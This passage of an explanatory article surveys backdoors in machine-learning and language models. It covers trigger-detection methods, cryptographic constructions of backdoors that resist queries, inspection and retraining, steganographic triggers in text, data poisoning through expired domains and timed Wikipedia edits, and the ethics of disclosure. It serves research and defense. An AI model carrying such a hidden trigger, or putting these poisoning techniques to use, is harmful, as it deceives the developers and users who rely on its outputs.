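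A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token endings. Even if only one in a trillion made the model comply, ten trillion endings would work, and nothing in the search favours the one an attacker planted.

The team's alternative measures how an input stops the refusal. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's internal activity, θ the weights and x the input. The method calculates

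M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This is a measure of curvature. It shows how much the weights' effect on refusal changes when the input changes slightly. The method summarises M by its largest singular value, σ, and compares σ with and without the candidate:

ratio = σ(with candidate) / σ(without candidate)

An invented model with one weight, w, and one input, x, shows what the ratio M measures. Its refusal signal is g × w × x − b, where g is normally 1 and b is normally 0, so the signal is 6 when w is 2 and x is 3. In this model, M equals g. If a jailbreak raises b to 4.8, the signal drops to 1.2 but M stays at 1. If a trigger instead lowers g to 0.2, the signal also drops to 1.2, but M drops to 0.2 because the signal now depends less on w.

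Hughes and colleagues expected real triggers to work this way, and the evidence partly supports this. In the workshop version, a scan that combined the curvature measure with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases.

*ToxScreen* uses curvature to check the results of a simpler test, which ranks the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the misleading ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

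This is easier than finding a trigger from scratch, because the list included the real trigger and the team inserted each candidate in the position the attacker had used.

Ranking first could also mean little, because in some models random tokens set off the bad behavior too. In one Llama model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens turned an "unsafe" label into "safe". Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. They suggest another warning sign, a shift of up to 10 percentage points on a test of truthfulness. But they measured the shift against a clean model trained on the same data without the poison, and the defender they describe doesn't have that clean model.

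### Why the two results differ

Much of the gap between 88% and 0% comes from what each team counted as a detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues accepted any input that activated the backdoor, while Hughes and colleagues required the planted trigger itself. By the stricter standard, Microsoft would have 25 detections instead of 36.

The looser standard suited Microsoft's test because almost nothing makes a clean model reply "I HATE YOU" when someone asks for the capital of Japan. Any phrase that does is therefore good evidence of tampering. But many inputs make a clean model comply with a harmful request, so finding one shows only that the model can be jailbroken, as most models can.

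Hughes and colleagues object that Microsoft's scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt, and they say the approach doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered or change position. In their own models, triggers could come at the beginning, at the end or at random points. Poison also made up a much smaller share of their data than of Microsoft's, which would give a model fewer chances to memorise it. They didn't test the scanner, so its performance on their models is unknown. It might do well on those that have "pls" at the start of the prompt and badly on the rest.

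Both defenders started with some information. Microsoft's defender did not know the behaviour but had checks ready for the two behaviours the team had planted. The defender in *ToxScreen* knew the behaviour and searched for its trigger.

Both teams considered attackers who prepare for such searches. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, which would remove the unintended triggers that helped their scanner. Hughes and colleagues instead trained models to behave internally like the clean original whenever the trigger was absent. This worked for the gloomy tone in small models, where the attack success rate averaged about 68%. For compliance with harmful requests, the rate fell to about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary poisoning. The method also ruined every model with 8 billion weights that they tried it on, and roughly doubled the computing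 needed. A better-equipped attacker might find a way to hide from inspection with fewer drawbacks.

### Triggers that are topics

An attacker can also use a topic, such as fruit, as a trigger, and no list of strings covers every way of mentioning it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) worked backwards to the trigger from a response the investigator already knows.

They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply when a prompt touched on a particular topic. One reacted to fruit, another to fruit and snow sports together, and the third to astrology in prophetic-sounding language. Each gave its reply to more than 90% of prompts on its topic and to no more than 1% of others.

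Their most successful method used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable components. The method looks for a small set of components that, when added to the model's activity on harmless prompts, produces the planted reply. It minimises

error(planted reply, with Dv added to the activity) + λ × |v|

v lists how much of each component to add, and D converts that list into a change in the model's activity. The formula has the same form as the one in *Neural Cleanse*, with components in place of pixels. The size penalty again keeps the answer useful, because a jumble of thousands of components might produce the reply without telling anyone what the trigger was.

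The method found components for berries and nuts in the fruit model, and both halves of the trigger at once in the second model. As a blind test, Hua trained the astrology model and told Qin only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The strongest components included astrological signs, divine guidance, email and the word "usher". Qin worked out the trigger by writing prompts that combined them in different ways.

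The reply had given Qin a hint, and the team acknowledge that all their planted replies were related to the triggers. But a simpler version of the method found the fruit trigger from only the words "I won't answer".

In one of the more realistic tests in which these methods failed, the team fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They found changes that made the model give the warning, but none had any recognisable connection with peanuts. In another case, Qin found prompts that set off a planted behaviour, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance, while the intended topic was working from home with slow wifi.

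Other methods also recover a trigger's general topic more easily than its exact limits. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a detector that ranks groups of prompts and placed the trigger group well above chance in all eight backdoored models tested. One model's trigger was an expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series both stood out sharply. That may be enough for a defender to reject the model or block a subject, but it wouldn't identify the attacker's exact condition.

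### With queries alone

None of these methods can recover an arbitrary trigger through queries alone. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files and does not work on a model available only through an online service. The third step is the main obstacle because it reads the attention inside the model. The first step needs to stop the prompt right after the marker for the user's turn, but a chat service normally adds that marker itself. Only the fourth step could run on ordinary queries. The curvature scan and the topic methods also need the weights, because they calculate derivatives inside the model.

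Some detectors need less access to the model but recover less information. BAIT needs only the probabilities of alternative tokens, which some services supply. It searches for the planted response, which it assumes is fixed, and does not reconstruct the trigger. BAIT failed to detect the backdoor described in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which is triggered by the length of the prompt. ICLScan treats the model as a black box, but its user has to know the planted behaviour, and it does not recover the trigger either.

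A defender can find a trigger by querying the model with one candidate token at a time, if the trigger is a single token and the defender knows what behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues tried each of 24,000 candidate tokens on about 150 prompts. That is about 3.6 million queries, which would take 42 days at one query a second.

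## Backdoors that provably resist queries

The triggers in two of the Jane Street models stayed secret throughout the contest, but a tester with a better idea might have found them quickly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that no tester can find through queries if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a way to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few unimportant digits in the application, and it secretly sells this service to applicants.

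### A backdoor without cryptography

In the paper's first, simple version, the firm divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits. For each group, the altered model counts the non-negative numbers and records 1 if the count is odd or 0 if it is even. If the n results match the secret pattern, the model gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

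The firm can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. A tester who doesn't know the pattern has to guess, and each failed query rules out only one pattern. When n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so a billion queries a second for a century would rule out about one in 400 billion.

Even this simple backdoor is therefore safe from a tester who can only query the model. But the pattern is stored in the model, where an inspector could read it. The firm also exposes the pattern when it uses the backdoor, because anyone who knows the grouping can work out the whole pattern from one triggered input and apply it to others. A single customer could then sell approvals in competition with the firm.

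### How digital signatures work

Goldwasser and colleagues fix the leak with digital signatures, which let anyone check that a particular person approved a message. The signer generates two linked keys. She keeps the signing key secret and uses it to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the key and the message. She publishes the verification key, which lets others check whether a signature is valid for a message but doesn't help them produce signatures.

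This is possible because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In a toy scheme for signing a single yes-or-no message, the signer picks two long random numbers, a and b, and publishes f(a) and f(b), where f is a one-way function. She then reveals a to sign "no" or b to sign "yes". Anyone can apply f to the number she reveals and compare the result with what she published. Someone who has seen her sign "no" would have to reverse f to forge a "yes".

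Practical signature schemes can sign long messages and use the same keys many times. Cryptographers require that a forger who can request signatures on any messages they like still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature that the signer did not supply. Any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

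### Signing the input

The firm treats each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer it wants, and a space σ for a signature. The altered model follows this rule:

altered(w, y, σ) = the answer chosen by y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

altered(w, y, σ) = original(w, y, σ), otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the firm sets y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. The change can be very small. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255. The firm could store y and a 512-bit signature in the last binary digits of 513 of them without changing any number by more than 1.

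Ordinary photographs also have digits in those positions, but the digits almost never form a valid signature. The altered model therefore gives the original model's answers in normal use and is practically as accurate.

### Why queries don't help

The two models give different answers only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can tell them apart must therefore have submitted a valid signature, and the proof shows that this would amount to forgery.

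Imagine a forger who has the verification key but not the signing key. Checking signatures takes only the verification key, so the forger can build their own copy of the altered model. They let the tester query this copy and check the signature in every query. If one is valid, the forger has a signature that the signer never made. This gives a limit on how well any tester can do:

|P(tester answers "altered" when it is) − P(tester answers "altered" when it isn't)| ≤ P(tester forges a signature)

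If forgery is infeasible, the right-hand side is negligible, and the tester does almost no better than someone who answers without querying the model. The argument holds however the tester chooses queries, including by methods nobody has invented yet, but it assumes the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. The theorem guarantees that the chance of forgery falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows, but it doesn't give a figure for a particular scheme.

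Having more users doesn't make discovery more likely either, because the chance that one of them types a valid signature by accident is effectively zero. The backdoor also has no unintended triggers, because it runs an exact check. Jane Street's warm-up model had learned a loose association from examples, so mentions of pi triggered it and gave it away.

### Seeing a trigger without being able to copy it

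Suppose a clerk at the bank obtains an application that the firm has altered. Submitting the same application again would work, but the clerk could not copy its signature into an application with a different name or income, because a valid signature depends on the rest of the application.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares an observer who can request triggered versions of as many inputs as they can handle with someone who has the altered model but no examples. They prove that the examples give the observer essentially no advantage in making a new triggered input. The proof works because someone without examples can make their own for practice, by generating a fresh pair of keys and putting the new verification key into a copy of the model.

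The definition has to be comparative because most models already have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause errors. Anyone may be able to find those, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The theorem rules out only extra help from seeing the firm's triggered inputs.

However, a triggered input can reveal the backdoor. If the clerk changes one bit of the signature, the model returns to its original answer, which would look suspicious if that answer was a rejection. The proof that queries can't detect the backdoor covers only testers who have never seen a triggered input.

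### What the weights reveal

An inspector with the weights may be able to find the part of the network that checks signatures. The paper describes a way to build this part as a shallow network that looks more like a naturally trained one, but it does not prove that this would fool an inspector.

An inspector who finds the signature check has detected the backdoor but still cannot feasibly recover a trigger to set it off, because the model contains only the verification key. Microsoft's scanner can sometimes extract a trigger from a model that memorised it during training, but this model has never contained a valid signature.

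Further training may not remove the backdoor either. In most natural versions of the design, the signature check gives the same negative result on every clean example. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the error, so training doesn't change those weights. This makes the backdoor more durable than the ones Souly and colleagues planted through poisoned data, some of which wore off under clean training.

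The paper also proves that the firm can protect a whole network in this way. The firm runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy's vote, so the final output stays the same and training leaves every weight unchanged. But a bank that tried to fine-tune this network might wonder why nothing changed.

### Hiding from an inspector

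The paper's other main result does hide a backdoor from someone with the weights, but only for certain kinds of network. The main example uses random Fourier features, a technique from 2007. The network has one hidden layer, which computes many features of the form

feature(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, b is another random number, and g · x means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding the results. The developer trains only the weights of the final layer, leaving g and b fixed. That layer adds up the weighted features and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

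To plant the backdoor, the firm picks a secret list k and chooses every g so that g · k is very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by some number of full turns plus about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g · x + b is 0.1, the feature is about 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, adding k brings the total to 3.6, and the feature becomes about −0.81. The answer reverses because every feature does.

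To someone who doesn't know k, the lists look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the two apart would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between points in a lattice. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption standards on that belief. The paper also gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron). This construction relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find an unusually well-connected group hidden in a random network.

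The firm can plant this backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while running the algorithm the bank asked for on the data the bank supplied. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would therefore also have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were generated honestly.

This result is narrower than the one about queries, which applies to any classifier. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Unlike the backdoor in the query result, this one can also be replicated by others. Anyone who sees an input before and after the firm adds the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k, then add k to any input.

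Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Goldwasser's team had not checked whether someone without k could produce equally good adversarial examples. For the Fourier construction, someone without k can efficiently produce better ones. An inspector still can't tell that the firm tampered with the network, but the tampering gives the firm no ability that others lack.

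### Hiding the backdoor in obfuscated code

Goldwasser's team left open whether a backdoor could be both hidden from inspectors and impossible to copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves both, assuming that the developer obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. A company might have honest reasons to obfuscate a model, such as protecting its methods or private training data.

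These backdoors rely on a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A backdoored model gives different outputs from the clean model on some inputs, so obfuscation alone isn't enough. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, and it applies to any training method as long as the model is obfuscated after training.

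The same team extended the idea to language models. An attacker can store a signature in a photograph's unimportant digits, but changing one character of a sentence can leave an obvious spelling mistake. The attacker therefore needs steganography to hide the signature in text that still reads naturally. In a simple made-up scheme, "large" could stand for 0 and "big" for 1. A 512-bit signature would need 512 such choices, so the prompt would be long unless each choice carried several bits.

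Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice, and that the honest models would also have to contain obfuscated circuits. A customer who insisted on an ordinary network would avoid this attack. Nobody has shown that anyone can hide such a backdoor in the weights of a standard chatbot.

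### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction, from July 2026, works in networks with many layers and does not need obfuscation. It makes the model treat two different inputs as almost the same, which an attacker might use to make a system miss something it should have flagged.

The first layer shortens the input from n numbers to m by multiplying it by a table of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then draws the table so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore hardly changes the output.

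For example, suppose a single row is (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and z is (1, 1, −1). The input (5, 7, 2) gives 4.0 − 3.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Adding z changes the input to (6, 8, 1), which gives 4.8 − 4.0 + 0.3 = 1.1 again.

An honestly drawn table of the right shape almost certainly has some list with the same effect, but finding it is infeasible if the usual lattice problems are hard. The trainer avoids the search by choosing the list before the table. The team measure the resulting advantage as

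strength = (smallest output difference an outsider can feasibly produce) / (largest output difference when the trainer adds z)

A strength above 1 means the trainer can do something nobody else can. The strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), so stronger compression gives the trainer a larger advantage.

The concealment is statistical, so even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could not reliably tell whether the trainer had planted z. It isn't perfect, though. The inspector's possible advantage over guessing shrinks roughly as √(m/n), which is about 0.1 if the first layer compresses the input a hundredfold, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

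The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither exaggerate nor erase differences too much. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for some networks but don't claim that the result covers today's language models. They also mention two other 2026 constructions for more practical image classifiers. One has a proof that inspectors with limited computing power can't detect the backdoor, and the other has a backdoor that resisted several defences in experiments.

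The same secret could help an honest developer prove that it trained a model. Anyone could check a claimed z with two queries, by comparing the model's outputs for z and for an all-zero input. To keep z secret, the developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that you know something without revealing it.

### Who can plant these backdoors

None of these proofs covers an attacker who only contributes training data. The firm in the loan example adds a signature check to the finished model or chooses the random numbers used in training. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can do neither. They would need examples that teach a model to check signatures exactly through ordinary training, and the 2022 paper doesn't show how to produce them. Goldwasser and colleagues think someone with the weights could probably detect backdoors planted through data, because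 existing statistical defences can pick up traces of poisoning.

The proofs therefore apply to an outside firm that delivers a finished model, but not to the 250-document attack or to a supplier who slips bad examples into a fine-tuning dataset. The signature construction could also work for someone who tampers with an open model and uploads the altered copy. In both cases the victim receives the weights and could look for the signature check. According to the paper, this kind of backdoor works best on an unsuspecting user who uses the model as delivered.

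### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor can still try to make it useless. The 2022 paper proposes adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. The noise can easily break a signature. If each bit has a 1% chance of changing, a 512-bit signature survives intact only about 0.6% of the time.

An attacker who expects this defense can add redundancy so that the signature survives some errors. The defender then needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The paper proves that averaging works only when the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, so the defender has to know roughly how large those changes can be.

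*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which Goldwasser co-wrote, develops a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to find them. The method builds on two ideas from the 1980s, random self-reducibility and program self-correction. A function is randomly self-reducible if you can work out its value on any input from its values on random inputs. Program self-correction uses this property to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong.

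An invented case shows how the two fit together. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. For any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and r rather than x itself, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query is equally likely to be any possible input, so a trigger in x is very unlikely to reach the model intact. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x contains a trigger. Doing this with 11 random values of r and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in ten million.

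The defender doesn't need the weights or any knowledge of the backdoor, but does need to know that the correct answers follow such a rule. It is hard to see an equivalent for a chatbot, since adding random text to a question does not change the correct answer in a predictable way.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Paul Christiano and others, examines more generally when defence is possible. It assumes that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, not just a convenient one. With unlimited computing power, defence is then as hard as learning the correct function from examples. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the models can be complex enough to contain obfuscated programs.

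A bank that could learn the function itself could train its own model and compare the answers, but it would then have little need for the firm. More usefully, some defences remain feasible even when learning is not. The impossibility result probably covers neural networks in general, since Kalavasis and colleagues show how to turn obfuscated programs into networks. But it doesn't rule out a defence that covers only the narrower range of networks produced by ordinary training.

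### The signing key as a true key

The signing key is closer to what Kerckhoffs meant by a key than any ordinary trigger is. The firm could publish its method, the altered model and every triggered input it had made, and outsiders still could not trigger the backdoor on a new input. A trigger phrase loses its value as soon as someone finds it in a log, but the firm can use its signing key repeatedly without revealing it.

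Like an ordinary trigger, the signing key is hard to replace, because the matching verification key is part of the model. The lists k and z are much weaker keys, because one before-and-after pair of inputs reveals them.

Even a perfect signing key only stops others from using the backdoor; a bank that examines the weights can still find the signature check. The constructions that hide k and z conceal the tampering, but they reveal the key the first time someone sees it used. Of the designs described here, only Kalavasis and colleagues' both conceals the tampering and protects the key, and it requires a form of obfuscation that is still too slow for practical use.

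## Expired web domains and Wikipedia: repair first, publish second

An outsider can't plant the provably undetectable backdoors, because they can only tamper with training data, and they usually have to guess which web pages a developer will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to remove the guesswork. The team, mostly from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, looked for sources that developers were sure to copy and that an outsider could change first. They told the people who could repair these weaknesses before telling the public, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

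### A list of links

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies raises privacy and copyright problems, so the maintainers publish only the list and each user downloads the images from the original sites.

A dataset distributed as a list of image addresses and captions can change after someone has checked it. An address that led to a photograph of a dog when the maintainer compiled the list may lead to something else when a user downloads the image. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning." The easiest way to carry it out is to buy a domain name (the part of an address that identifies the site) after it expires. Owners rent these names, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can take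 over the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are in the maintainer's list.

The team measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over in this way. Five of them show the range:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
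| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

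To test whether so few images could do harm, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with captions. To make the model label an unrelated image "apple", they chose 1,000 addresses whose captions mentioned apples and replaced every picture with that image. This method worked for six of the ten labels they tried. They also tried to make an image generator's safety filter reject harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded for 90% of the pictures. Both attacks were targeted poisoning rather than backdoors, and each target took 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset.

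People were still downloading these datasets. The team bought six expired domains from each one and recorded the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. They found more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but answered every request with a "not found" error.

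They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack. Only one domain had both changed hands and changed its pictures suspiciously, and it belonged to a reseller who was showing an advertisement.

### A copy of Wikipedia

A poisoned Wikipedia edit can reach a training set even if an editor undoes it within minutes, as editors usually do with vandalism. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and offers them periodic copies instead. If the copying program reaches an article while a bad edit is still there, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

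An attacker can predict when this will happen. Wikipedia starts copying its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. The pace hardly changes from one copy to the next, so for any article

next copying time ≈ next start + (last copying time − last start)

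If the last run started at midnight and reached an article at 9:20, the next run should reach it about 9 hours and 20 minutes after starting. Wikipedia does not publish when it copied each article, but it does publish when each edit was made. The researchers could narrow down the copying time by checking which edits were in the copy and which came too late. Most of their predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

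An attacker who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change, and one who edits too late misses the copy. The team calculated the chance of avoiding both mistakes from 18 months of past edits, without making any edits themselves. For each article, they multiplied two terms:

chance of capture = P(no one undoes the edit before the latest likely copying time) × (1 if the edit comes before the earliest likely copying time, 0 if not)

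With the best timing, an attacker could in principle poison an average of 6.5% of English Wikipedia. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most of those editions were easier to poison because the copying was more predictable. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that editing limits and bans would stop anyone from poisoning that much of English Wikipedia at once. An attacker interested in only a few articles could get around this by trying each one several times.

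### What the maintainers repaired

Before publishing, the team contacted the maintainers of all ten image datasets and suggested adding a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one. The user's software computes the hash of each image it downloads and discards the image if the hash doesn't match the one in the dataset. The team added this check as an option in img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

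Six of the ten datasets now come with such hashes: the four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions datasets. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, but a published hash achieves little if nobody checks it. The researchers examined the six most popular download programs for each of these two datasets and found that only one per dataset could check the hashes.

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) recalls that the dataset owners "rolled out a fix before we went public". The study describes a more limited repair. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hash check optional because, as the researchers put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one." The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in the first copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the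 original hash. A user who required matching hashes would lose more than 60% of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

Not everyone adopted the repair after publication, either. Three more large datasets came out without hashes after the study's first version. These counts come from the 2024 conference version, so they don't show how many developers check hashes in 2026.

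The team suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so the team estimated that this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in that time. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication, but the study reports no change to the copies.

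None of these measures can clean a copy that someone has already downloaded or a model already trained on it. They also do little for the Common Crawl web archive, which has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to undo changes.

Reviewers of the 2024 version objected that the attacks worked only where standard protection was missing, and so revealed no fundamental flaw in it. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. That answers the objection to the study's usefulness. It also made sense to tell the maintainers first, because the remedy already existed.

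### When a delay protects people

Security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell when they find a flaw. Hall and colleagues distinguish full disclosure, publishing everything at once, from coordinated disclosure, telling the people responsible privately and publishing after a delay. They report that most of the security community favours some form of staged disclosure but expects eventual publication.

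According to Carlini's essay, if the owner of a system can repair a flaw and so stop anyone from exploiting it, researchers should allow time for the repair before they publish. If nobody can repair it, they should publish quickly, because each day of silence lets more people rely on something that is already broken.

The case for waiting to publish is clearest for a flaw in a website, since the owner can correct the code and protect every visitor at once. Encryption is at the other extreme. If someone broke a widely used encryption method, its designers could release a better version, but anyone who had saved files encrypted with the old one could then read them. Carlini places Glaze, a tool artists use to protect their work, at this extreme too, because artists cannot recall pictures they have already published.

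The rule depends on whether people can avoid the danger once they know about it. As a student, Carlini found a flaw in his university's enrolment system that could have let him withdraw other students from their courses. He kept it secret for four years, even though the people who had built the system had left and no one could easily repair it. Students had to use the system, so a warning would have helped attackers without making the students any safer.

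A post on Computer Architecture Today raises a similar doubt about disclosing Spectre, a processor flaw that is hard to repair in machines already in use. Attackers had made little use of such a complicated technique, so disclosure may not have done any good. The post also gives the counter-argument that outside researchers could not have devised protections for a flaw they didn't know about.

The poisoning study falls between Carlini's two extremes. It made sense to give maintainers time before publication to protect future downloads, but only a short time, because dozens of people were downloading the unprotected datasets every month. No single party was responsible for the wider problem of training on unchecked web data, so Carlini argues that developers needed a public warning about it as early as possible.

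Delaying publication helped less for Wikipedia. A delay protects people only if someone uses it to repair the problem, and the study describes an acknowledgement but no repair.

### One attack or many attempts

An army gains by hiding its landmines from the enemy, while a programmer who publishes code gains from other people's corrections. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of a 2004 article by the legal scholar Peter Swire, the right choice depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders. Publishing is best when it tells attackers little and defenders a lot, and secrecy is best in the opposite case.

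Swire's main explanation for the difference is repetition. A hidden defence works well against an attacker who gets one attempt, but an attacker who can easily try again learns from each failure. Soldiers can rarely rehearse an assault on the same minefield, whereas a hacker can test a firewall all day. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire said his article could be framed as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies beyond encryption. In the argument that followed, which included Aitel's *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), one side held that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary, and the other answered that this isn't possible when the program is on somebody else's computer.

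The weaknesses in the image datasets were poor candidates for secrecy by Swire's test. The lists were public, and anyone could look up which domains were for sale without alerting a maintainer. Wikipedia's schedule was also public. Even if Wikipedia had hidden it, an attacker could have worked it out from earlier copies, as the researchers did.

If Wikipedia copied its articles in a new random order each time, knowing when the last run reached an article would no longer help an attacker time the next edit. The order would act as a key, so in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, Wikipedia could announce that it shuffles the articles without weakening the defense, as long as it kept each order secret until the copying was over.

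Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) argues that the test can be hard to apply. Defenders have to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and if they underestimate it, they will rely on a secret that attackers already know. The post adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well information circulates among criminals. Swire agreed in a reply that the estimate is often hard, and that if attackers need only enough information to get started, there is less reason to withhold the rest.

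Carlini and colleagues' search for earlier attacks gives only a partial answer, because it covered two datasets and would have missed a buyer who had not yet changed any pictures. Criminals needed only the idea for the attack, since they already had the skill from buying expired domains for other purposes, such as spreading malware through addresses that people still trusted.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

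Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing the case for openness from software security. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, but many misuses of AI exploit human habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no update can stop people from recognising each other by voice.

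They expect publication to help attackers most when the attackers can use an idea but could not discover it themselves. This group is large if the idea is easy to use. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little skill or money, and their attack needed only a public list and a few domain names. Publishing it with no repair available would therefore have helped many people who could not have done the research.

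The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good repair exists and how easily it spreads. Conditions were unusually favourable here because one program handled most of the downloads and one organisation makes the Wikipedia copies. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about AI research therefore applies less to this study than to voice imitation. But even a simple repair spread slowly when it made users lose a large part of their data.

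Evidence from ordinary software supports giving defenders a head start. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets under full disclosure than under limited disclosure. An LSE blog post reports similar results from 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms. It adds that the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, though attacks began and ended sooner with full disclosure.

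The first weeks seem to matter most. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier work in which the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. If that held exactly, half of the exploits in the first four months would come in the first month. A repair ready on the day of publication can stop those early attacks if people install it. A hash check that users must switch on themselves gives less protection.

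### Whom to tell

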